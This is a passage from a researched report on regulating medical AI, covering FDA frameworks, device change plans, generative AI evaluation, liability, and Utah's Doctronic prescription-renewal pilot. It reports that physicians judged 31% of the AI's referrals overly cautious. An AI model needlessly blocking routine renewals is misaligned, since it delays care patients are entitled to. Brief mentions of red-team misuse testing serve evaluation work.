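Safety is even harder to judge from so few people. Some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea, so the trial detected fairly common side effects, but it could easily have missed rarer ones. If a serious reaction affects one patient in 100, there is a 58% chance that none of the 54 people given the drug in a trial will have it. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that people live with for years. The results on quality of life were "largely inconclusive", though coughing seemed to improve at the highest dose. Xu and colleagues called for longer trials with more varied patients from around the world.

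Companies often run a Phase 2b trial at this point to settle the dose and confirm that the effect is real. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico would skip that step in China and go directly to Phase 3 while it prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. Skipping Phase 2b saves time, but a much larger trial then starts with little evidence about the dose.

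The Phase 3 trial, which Insilico announced in July 2026, should settle much more. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls it "surprisingly traditional". The double-blind trial will randomly assign 320 patients to rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If half of them take rentosertib, the chance of missing a reaction that affects one in 100 patients falls to about 20%. The trial will not show whether rentosertib is better than the established drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone. Both have side effects and limited benefits, but Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* notes that they will be hard to displace because they are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper.

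### When AI helps to produce the evidence

A trial can catch mistakes made by an AI system that picked the drug. It offers much less protection against mistakes by an AI system that helps run the trial, for example by choosing patients or measuring results, because those mistakes can corrupt the evidence. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) makes the same distinction, excluding drug discovery but covering AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

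The draft asks a company to first state the exact question the AI model will help answer. The company then defines the context of use, meaning what the model does and whether other evidence will feed into the same decision. Next it separately rates model influence, which is how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong answer would be. Together, these ratings give the model risk, which determines how much proof the FDA expects.

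The FDA works through two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to decide who can safely go home. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses photographs to check whether each vial holds the right amount.

| | Drug A: who needs hospital monitoring? | Drug B: are the vials correctly filled? |
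|---|---|---|
| Context of use | The model alone sorts participants, using their characteristics and laboratory results | The model checks every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High: a participant could have the reaction at home | High: patients could get the wrong dose |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

An error could hurt someone in both cases, and the rating differs only because Drug B has an independent check.

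After rating the risk, the company writes a credibility plan and should discuss it with the FDA before carrying it out. For a high-risk model, the plan has to describe how the model works, where its training data came from and how the company will test it. The test data must be independent of the training data, perhaps from a different trial, and every performance figure needs a confidence interval. The company then carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from it, and decides with the FDA whether the model is good enough for that use.

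The FDA's examples stop at the risk rating, but the rarer the reaction to Drug A, the harder it would be to show that the model can predict it. The dangerous error is sending home someone who then has the reaction. If only ten people in the test data had the reaction and the model correctly flagged all ten, the result would still be compatible with a model that misses three cases in ten.

If the evidence falls short, the FDA says a company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously or add training data, add controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or drop the proposed use. The obvious fix for Drug A, having a doctor confirm each decision to send someone home, might not help much, given the experiment in which wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists. In its draft, the FDA sensibly asks companies to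 test the human and the model together. It would be safer to keep everyone in hospital for one more trial, in which the model makes predictions but nobody acts on them.

The framework was still a draft in late August 2026, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which is mainly about the rules for medical software. In January, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which FDA (2026) presents as a common basis for using AI to generate evidence. But the FDA has since lost its commissioner and its chief AI officer. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft framework names as a contact, as saying it is unclear who now leads the agency-wide work.

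Even a final version would not be binding, since FDA guidance is only a recommendation. But most companies have a strong reason to follow it, because they need the FDA's approval to sell a drug and the agency can reject evidence it doesn't believe.

### Faster discovery and slower trials

In the article *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico says it now takes an average of 13 months to go from starting a project to choosing a drug candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told Clinical Research News that after this point "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The lead investigator of the Phase 3 trial expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

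Many of the delays have little to do with science. HHS calculates that companies take an average of 380 days from asking the FDA for an early meeting to applying for permission to test a drug in people. Ethics review and contract negotiations can then add as much as 13 months before the first patient enrols. The National Cancer Institute's standard is that hospitals should be ready to start a trial within 90 days, but some take more than 160.

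AI would strain this system if many companies produced candidates at Insilico's pace, because they would compete for the same hospitals, reviewers and patients, and AI can't increase the number of people with a rare lung disease. One drug in Phase 3 doesn't show that this is happening. Better candidates would help more than faster ones because fewer trials would fail, but there is little evidence yet that AI chooses better candidates. *AI Meets IPF* acknowledged in 2025 that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

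### Proposals to shorten the process

In June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms aimed mainly at early trials. The FDA would tell companies more clearly which data they need before a first human trial, and would sometimes accept safety tests in one animal species instead of two. HHS thinks asking only for what is necessary at this stage could save 6 to 12 months. In a proposed pilot programme, universities, contract research companies and other approved institutions would help prepare and review applications, and the FDA would keep the power to stop a trial.

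Supporters mainly cite competition with other countries. China overtook the United States in its share of Phase 1 trials in 2021, and Australia lets trials begin within 70 days of receiving a final plan. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) describes proposals from both parties in Congress that borrow from the Australian system. Patients may also get new treatments sooner. Collecting unnecessary data, such as long-term stability tests for a drug that volunteers will take for two weeks, does not protect anyone.

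Francisco Beca, of the AI clinical-trial company QuantHealth, calls the HHS plan a step in the right direction but doubts that faster regulation will produce more successful drugs. He told Bilodeau (2026, *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*) that companies often design their trials badly. His firm has an interest in saying so, but by HHS's own figures, 45% of changes to trial plans were at least partly avoidable, which supports his claim. The pilot also needs a safeguard against conflicts of interest, because contract research companies get their income from the firms whose applications they would review.

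In April 2026 the FDA asked how AI might improve dose selection, safety monitoring, recruitment and decisions about whether to continue a drug's development, and it received nearly 200 comments. According to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, companies and academics wanted clearer goals and ways to measure success. They were right to ask, because several of these uses would put AI inside the trial, where its mistakes are hardest to notice.

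The most consequential proposal concerns the evidence needed at the end of the process to prove that a drug works. In its 2019 draft guidance, the FDA treated two good trials as the standard. A new draft from June 2026 makes this one of several options and, as Cooley explains, expands the situations in which a single trial with supporting evidence could be enough. There is a reasonable case for this, since one large trial at many hospitals can be more convincing than two small ones, and a rare disease may not have enough patients for two trials.

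Faster discovery makes the change riskier, however. By the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has about a one-in-40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a one-in-1,600 chance of appearing to work in two. If 40 useless drugs reach final testing, about one will pass a single trial. If AI raises the number to 400, about ten will pass a single trial, but probably none would pass two.

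The supporting evidence is meant to catch these cases, but one accepted kind is an explanation of how the drug acts in the body. The heart drugs of the 1980s had such an explanation, and a drug that AI designed to block a particular target will nearly always have one too, whether or not it helps patients.

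## How the FDA handles medical AI that changes after approval

A drug keeps the same formula after the FDA approves it, so its trial results still apply ten years later. But the maker of medical software may retrain it on new data, and the product on sale then differs slightly from the one the FDA reviewed. The software's accuracy can also shift without any change to the software itself, because a hospital has bought new scanners or started treating different patients.

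The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Few of them went through anything like a drug trial. The American Hospital Association puts the share that came through the 510(k) procedure at over 96%, as 24x7 reports. In a 510(k) application, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without testing it on new patients. (Strictly speaking, the FDA "clears" these devices and "approves" only the riskiest ones.)

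Under the ordinary rules, a company needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That works for a hip implant redesigned every few years, but a company that wanted to retrain its software every few months would spend much of its time waiting for clearance, and might leave a known weakness in place to avoid the paperwork.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

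Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic, whose electronic records system many American hospitals use, supplied a model that repeatedly scored patients' risk of sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76% and 83% of the time. Wong's team found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

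At the alert level the team tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis. It still raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and 88% of those alerts were false. Epic objected that hospitals had to tune the model before using it, and in 2022 it released a version they could train on their own records. The objection is fair, but it also means that a hospital can learn little from a maker's accuracy figure about how well the model will work on its own patients.

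The FDA had never reviewed this model, so FDA procedures did not cause the failure. But 510(k) clearance would not have required testing the model at each hospital either.

A second study by Wong's group shows how accuracy can change even when the software doesn't. In 24 hospitals, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The mix of patients had changed, and many had a new infection that looked rather like sepsis.

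### Recalls of authorised devices

The best recent evidence on devices that the FDA did authorise comes from recalls. In a 2025 *JAMA Health Forum* study, Branden Lee and colleagues traced 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. The most common reason was wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the products involved had no reported clinical validation.

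A recall rate of about 6% is not alarming, and a software recall often means only that the maker sends out a correction. The early timing of the recalls is more worrying, because it suggests that testing the devices on patients before sale would have caught some of the faults.

A device may also have no recalls because nobody is checking it. Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports of malfunctions or injuries for 823 AI devices, nearly all about a handful of products. The reporting system relies on someone noticing that a particular device did something wrong. A doctor can notice that a machine has stopped working, but no single doctor would see that software that used to miss 10% of tumours now misses 15%.

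### Permission in advance

In 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on software that learns. The American Medical Association's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes* quotes the FDA's admission that the "traditional paradigm of medical device regulation" did not suit products that could keep adapting. The FDA proposed that companies describe future changes, and the tests for them, when they first apply. This proposal became the predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA accepts a plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as each one passes its test.

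The FDA began accepting plans for later changes to AI devices in 2020, according to Covington, before it had a law or guidance on them. One early plan covered Caption Guidance, software that coaches nurses as they take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Officials could learn from real applications before they wrote general rules, which is probably why the rules are practical.

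The guidance divides a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each change precisely enough to test. "Improve accuracy" is too vague, but "retrain on images from two more makes of scanner" would do.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test the new version and release it. The company fixes the pass marks before it sees any results.
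- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the tests would catch the risks.

The changes also have to keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for software that detects broken wrists could not add lung cancer detection. If the company departs from its plan in a way that matters for safety or effectiveness, it needs a new application. Congress also requires a rival that claims its device is equivalent to one with a plan to compare it with the version the FDA cleared, not an updated one. Otherwise each new product could be compared with an updated version of the last, and devices on the market could become very different from anything the FDA had reviewed.

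### A worked example

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves urgent cases to the front of the radiologist's queue. Its plan allows one change, retraining on X-rays from additional hospitals. The company sets aside 1,000 X-rays that it will never use for training. Of these, 200 show a collapsed lung, and 40 of the 200 come from portable machines that hospitals wheel to a patient's bed.

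A new version has to catch at least 180 of the 200 collapsed lungs and leave at least 700 of the other 800 X-rays unflagged. Catching 180 of 200 is a measured rate of 90%, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 85%, the lowest rate that the company and the FDA have agreed to accept. On X-rays from portable machines, the version on sale catches 36 collapsed lungs, and the new version can miss at most two more than it does.

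| Requirement | First retrained version | Second retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| At least 180 of 200 collapsed lungs caught | 186: pass | 178: fail |
| At least 700 of 800 other X-rays passed over | 720: pass | 744: pass |
| At least 34 of 40 caught on portable machines | 37: pass | 35: pass |
| Result | The company may release it | The company may not release it under the plan |

The second version raises fewer false alarms, and some hospitals might prefer it. But the company agreed in advance that missed cases mattered more, and it can't change its mind after seeing the results without going back to the FDA.

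The impact assessment for this plan would need to account for repeated attempts. If the software catches only 85% of collapsed lungs, a single version has about a 3% chance of passing the first test by luck. If the company trains 20 such versions and tries each on the same X-rays, the chance that at least one passes rises to roughly 40%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or require fresh X-rays.

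Plans also work only when each update is a separate version that someone can test before release. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, notes that as of November 2024 the FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning during use. A retraining plan doesn't address changes in patients or equipment unless the company also monitors for them.

### The 2026 paper on generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content in response to almost any input, which makes it much harder to test against a fixed set of X-rays. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the problem, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no rules, and it leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The FDA took nearly six years to get from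 its 2019 discussion paper to final guidance on change plans. At that pace, it would issue rules for generative AI in 2032.

An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions an apparent exception, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its language model talks to the patient, but the medical decisions follow a fixed protocol, which may explain why HHS does not count it.

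Engineers usually test medical software on a representative sample of the inputs it will receive. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA as saying that for generative AI the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". The paper therefore proposes deciding first how risky a product is and then how much evidence its maker should provide.

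The FDA rates risk on two axes. One is what the software does. It may give information without pointing to any action, direct someone to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act by itself. The other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Three of the paper's examples would fall roughly here:

| Product | What it does | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs action | Limited |
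| An app that tells a patient how to adjust a daily insulin dose | Directs action | Severe |
| Software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself | Acts alone | Severe |

The scheme resembles the FDA's draft framework for AI evidence about drugs, which also combines the model's role with the consequences of an error. The grid is useful for comparing products that differ on one axis, such as the first two in the table, but not products that differ on both. For example, software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for a confirmed throat infection is more independent than the insulin app, but its mistakes would usually do less harm. Covington adds that the paper leaves out how much evidence the FDA would expect in each part of the grid and how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices.

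The FDA is right to judge outputs by their substance. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice any less directive. Risk can also increase during a conversation. A patient might start by asking what insulin does and end by asking how much to take, so testing only single questions would miss the increase in risk.

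### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering "competency-based evaluation" for generative AI, an approach similar to how medical schools assess students. Schools can't test students on every case they will meet, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise the students' practice and reassess them later.

The first stage would be a large set of tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten areas, including medical knowledge, dose calculations, communication, consistency when someone rewords a question, and performance for different groups of patients. Some tests would check whether the software recognises an emergency, since it could fail either by reassuring a patient with a heart attack or by sending everyone to hospital. Others would check whether it indicates when it is uncertain and whether users can get it to perform tasks beyond its purpose.

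Companies would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, as they do in a change plan. The examiners, including any AI models, should be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model. This is sensible, although two models from different companies may have learned the same errors from the same medical literature.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, would check performance in real or realistic conditions. The FDA describes five methods, which expose patients to progressively more risk:

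1. The company runs the software on records of past patients.
2. A hospital runs it alongside normal care and records the outputs, but nobody acts on them. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.
3. Actors play patients and talk to the software.
4. Clinicians judge its outputs on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The FDA does not think every device would need the fifth method. But a company would learn little about a product for patients from the second method alone, because it wouldn't measure what people do with the answers. In the research that Naked Capitalism described, chatbots did far better by themselves than when members of the public used them. Testing with actors would help, provided they didn't know the diagnosis they were supposed to reach.

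Regulators also have to decide how well a device must perform. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the FDA's suggestion that performance "might be compared to that of a panel of qualified clinicians", or to that of a median clinician. A median clinician seems a reasonable standard for patients who would otherwise see no doctor, but a poor one for those who would otherwise see a specialist. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion often helps, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake.

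Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the two stages are new. Device companies already have to verify that a product meets its specifications and validate that it works for its users, and new names for these steps may only confuse people. Lenz, a device-regulation expert at a law firm, also thinks the FDA skipped the first question, how a company should specify what an open-ended product has to do. Without a specification, it's hard to say what would count as a failure.

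### Foundation models and agents

Many companies build their devices on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company developed. The device company may not know what data the model was trained on or how the developer tested it. The developer may also update the model without much warning, which will change how the device behaves even though the device company changed nothing.

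Change plans fit this situation badly, because a company can't list in advance the changes another company will make. The FDA asks whether contracts and technical controls could help. A device company could pay to stay on one version of the model, or insist on notice before an update. It could also rerun its original tests frequently. In 2024, Innolitics proposed running them nightly, which would catch an unannounced update within a day if the tests covered whatever had changed.

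The paper also suggests voluntary master files, in which a model developer would give the FDA confidential information about its model's design, training data, known failures and update policy. Device companies could then refer to the file in their own applications without seeing it. The FDA has long used such files in other areas. A lawyer who spoke to MedTech Dive compared them to those of a drug capsule maker, which has to tell the FDA what is in its capsules but doesn't want to tell its customers.

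A file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device company would still have to show that its own product was safe. But developers have little reason to take part, because medicine is a small part of their business and a file might expose faults that lawyers could later use against them. Device companies could give developers a reason to file by choosing models that had files, but only if the file made clearance noticeably faster.

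Small errors can also build up in AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps, often using other software. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task goes right only about 90% of the time. The FDA rightly suggests testing whether an agent detects when a tool has failed, and whether it stops for human approval before doing something irreversible. However, many agents that book appointments or write up notes would not count as medical devices, so the FDA would not test them.

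### The comments

The FDA took comments until October 19, 2026. It received more than 500, and their advice varied, according to RAPS's news report *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, says the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them only to decide how much evidence and monitoring a product needs. It fears that the grid could become an unofficial classification system, in which a small difference in wording leads to a much heavier burden and companies design their products around the boundaries. It also asks for clear criteria and worked examples, because without them two reviewers might place the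 same product differently.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because passing an exam might suggest a general ability that the software lacks. It would rather test each task the product has to perform. The objection is a good one, because a doctor who can interpret a difficult scan can nearly always calculate a dose, but a model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

The Chamber's argument about products for patients is less convincing. It says the FDA should not presume they are riskier, since a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's visit is harmless compared with one that changes a prescription. That is true, but the grid already separates those two tools. When the advice and its consequences are the same, a patient is less able than a doctor to spot a mistake, and in Shekar's study lay readers trusted inaccurate answers almost as much as accurate ones.

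Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that doctors' and hospitals' groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for oversight proportionate to risk, which the Chamber also supports.

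*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, a lobby group for device makers, thought the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted new procedures. In 2024, the FDA's advisers could not agree on whether makers, hospitals or the FDA should be responsible for AI devices, and according to RAPS, some asked whether the FDA should be involved at all.

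### Who answers for errors

American law has no special rule for injuries caused by medical AI. A patient can sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, or the maker for selling a defective product. Makers have a partial defence if they properly warned the doctor, who is supposed to pass the warning on. The Supreme Court has blocked many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's full approval process, but generally not over those with a 510(k) clearance. Most AI devices have 510(k) clearance, so their makers can in principle be sued, although courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product".

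Doctors worry that, in practice, they will be blamed for AI errors. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes a "no-win" position in which doctors have to answer for decisions made with software they may not fully understand. They look careless if they follow a wrong suggestion or override a correct one. In 2024, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, complained that under a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare, "solely the clinician" is liable if an algorithm discriminates against a patient, Law360 reported. That overstates the problem, because the rule also covers hospitals and insurers, though it generally doesn't cover the companies that write the software.

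The doctors are right about errors that only the maker could have found. A radiologist can't tell from one scan that software performs badly on a certain type of machine, and Dratsch's experiment showed that even experienced radiologists readily follow wrong suggestions. Making doctors liable for every such error would do little to help them catch it.

But "developers, not doctors" leaves out the hospital. The sepsis alarm failed in Michigan partly because of who the patients were and how staff there recorded their care, and only the hospital had the records that showed this. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working, though in her experience they don't always do so, and that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. Large teaching hospitals already do much of this work, but a small rural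 hospital often has nobody who can. It needs the maker to do the testing, and the maker needs the hospital's data. It would make sense for the FDA to ask for this data sharing in the maker's application, before an injury leads to a dispute between the two.

### Less proof before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after sale. This is the most consequential proposal in the agency's paper, though it takes up one sentence. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists some of the monitoring methods, including repeating the original tests, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watching for a decline in performance.

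Innolitics strongly supports the exchange because a study before sale measures only one version on one group of patients, and it can bankrupt a small company before it has earned anything. Monitoring covers the versions and patients in actual use, and it can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers and has campaigned for this change since 2024, so it is not neutral. But the sepsis alarm supports its point, because no study in 2019 could have shown how the model would perform in a pandemic.

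In an earlier consultation, covered by MedTech Dive, a lobby group for device makers argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. However, the sepsis model's alerts rose by 43% even though it didn't change by itself either.

The faster monitoring detects a problem, the more patients it can protect. For example, imagine that 10,000 patients a month use a symptom checker, 2% of them have a dangerous condition, and an update reduces the share of these cases it catches from 90% to 80%. If independent clinicians reviewed 200 randomly chosen conversations a month, they would see about four dangerous cases. They would need around 70 to have a good chance of noticing the decline, which would take about 17 months. In that time, the software would miss about 340 more dangerous cases than it would have without the update.

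The company could do far better by finding out what happened to patients afterwards. If hospitals reported every dangerous case among its users, it would have 200 cases a month to check and could notice the decline within weeks. Breast-screening programmes already work this way. But when a chatbot on a patient's phone gives advice, usually nobody finds out whether it was right.

The FDA's experience with drugs shows the risk of relying on promises of later evidence. Since 1992 the agency has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases based on early signs of benefit, if they then run a trial to confirm it. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had unfinished trials, and about a third of those were past their planned completion dates. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, stayed on sale until 2023, although its confirming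 trial had failed in 2019. A company already selling its product has little reason to finish the trial quickly, and patients and doctors who use the product often defend it.

Lenz points out that the FDA has offered device makers a similar exchange before, in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to follow through. Its caution is understandable if it can't be sure of getting the later evidence. But the FDA is trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, in which selected digital health companies collect data from real use without first getting authorisation. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

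Shadow deployment would supply much of what supporters want from monitoring, because it would test the software with real patients and equipment before anyone relied on it. This takes time, but the delay seems clearly worth it for software that orders stroke treatment by itself. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) explains that W. Nicholson Price, a law professor, wants regulators to go further and test whether AI can work with little supervision from clinicians, because the places with the fewest doctors have the most to gain from it. Those places are also the least able to notice when the AI goes wrong, which is a reason to require more evidence before sale.

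The exchange looks reasonable for products like the poison ivy chatbot, whose mistakes do little harm and soon become obvious. For anything riskier, the FDA could grant an authorisation that expires on a set date unless the company has submitted good results. A delay in submitting them would then hurt the company more than patients. This might need a new law because, according to Lenz, the FDA may lack the authority for some of the post-sale controls that Lenz describes.

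## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026, a company called Doctronic began letting people in Utah renew prescriptions through an AI system. State law reserves that decision for licensed professionals, but the state agreed not to enforce the relevant rules for 12 months while it monitored the trial. This kind of arrangement, in which a product runs under supervision with some rules waived for a limited time, is called a regulatory sandbox.

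### What the sandbox law allows

Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can relax a state rule for one company and one product, but only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The agreement initially lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it or end it at any time. The office must by law audit the companies, and it must report to the legislature every year.

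The law is meant to solve a problem similar to the one at Asilomar, where nobody could measure the danger of an organism without making it. Legislators want evidence before they let software renew prescriptions, but nobody can collect that evidence from real patients while such renewals are illegal.

The office started with smaller projects. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. A state can waive only its own rules, so the prescription pilots also depend on the FDA. KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

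### The Doctronic agreement

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is the version both sides signed in October 2025. It lists 192 drugs, though some later accounts give 191 or "about 190". Most are common treatments for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The list includes vitamins and laxatives, but also blood thinners such as apixaban, which can cause fatal bleeding.

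The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't issue a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and patients have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks this against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The patient then answers questions about what the drug is for, whether it still works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician too.

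Physicians check less as the pilot proceeds:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement required 250 patients in total before phase 2, whichever drugs they took. Medical Economics (2026) incorrectly reported at the launch that the rule was 250 for each class of drug, but the state has since adopted a similar rule. Each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, phase 1 will cover at least 2,250 prescriptions. This is a clear improvement, because under the original rule, 250 people renewing allergy tablets could have allowed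 unsupervised renewals of blood thinners.

A more serious gap in the agreement is that it sets no pass mark for anything Doctronic has to measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI. The state was stricter with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

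Utah waived two kinds of rule for Doctronic. It won't treat the company's use of AI as practising without a licence, and it won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Injured patients can still sue. The office now says the licensing standards for responsible doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the second waiver.

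### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review each recommendation agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate 97% of the time. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

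For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second would have renewed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician would have renewed without more information | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the physician agreed that this was necessary | 19 |
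| AI referred the case and the physician thought it overly cautious | 9 |

The two cases in the third row matter most, because those patients would have received their drugs without a physician's review. At that rate, this would happen to about 200 patients in every 10,000 requests. Most would probably have been fine, since the physicians wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

The 91% figure is more informative than the 97%. Only cases where the first physician hesitated went to a second, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 66 approved cases, they would probably have questioned some. They overruled the first physician in about two-thirds of the cases they did review, so the doctors also disagreed among themselves. Neither figure would have met the pass mark Utah set for Legion.

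The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board note that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. This is a fair defence of the system, since it can't be expected to match every doctor when doctors disagree among themselves. But the reviewers worked from information the AI had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the AI didn't find out, the reviewing physician could easily miss it too.

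The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review, but its findings do not seem to have appeared yet. In October 2026 the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). The state would have done better to have these evaluators in place before the first patient used the system.

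About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

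### What a clean record can prove

A small pilot can record no serious injuries even if the AI system is fairly dangerous. If the system seriously harms a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients is seriously harmed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest *p* reasonably compatible with seeing no serious harm is usually taken to be the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n*. For example, if the true rate were 1.2%, there would be a 5% chance of no serious harm among 250 patients.

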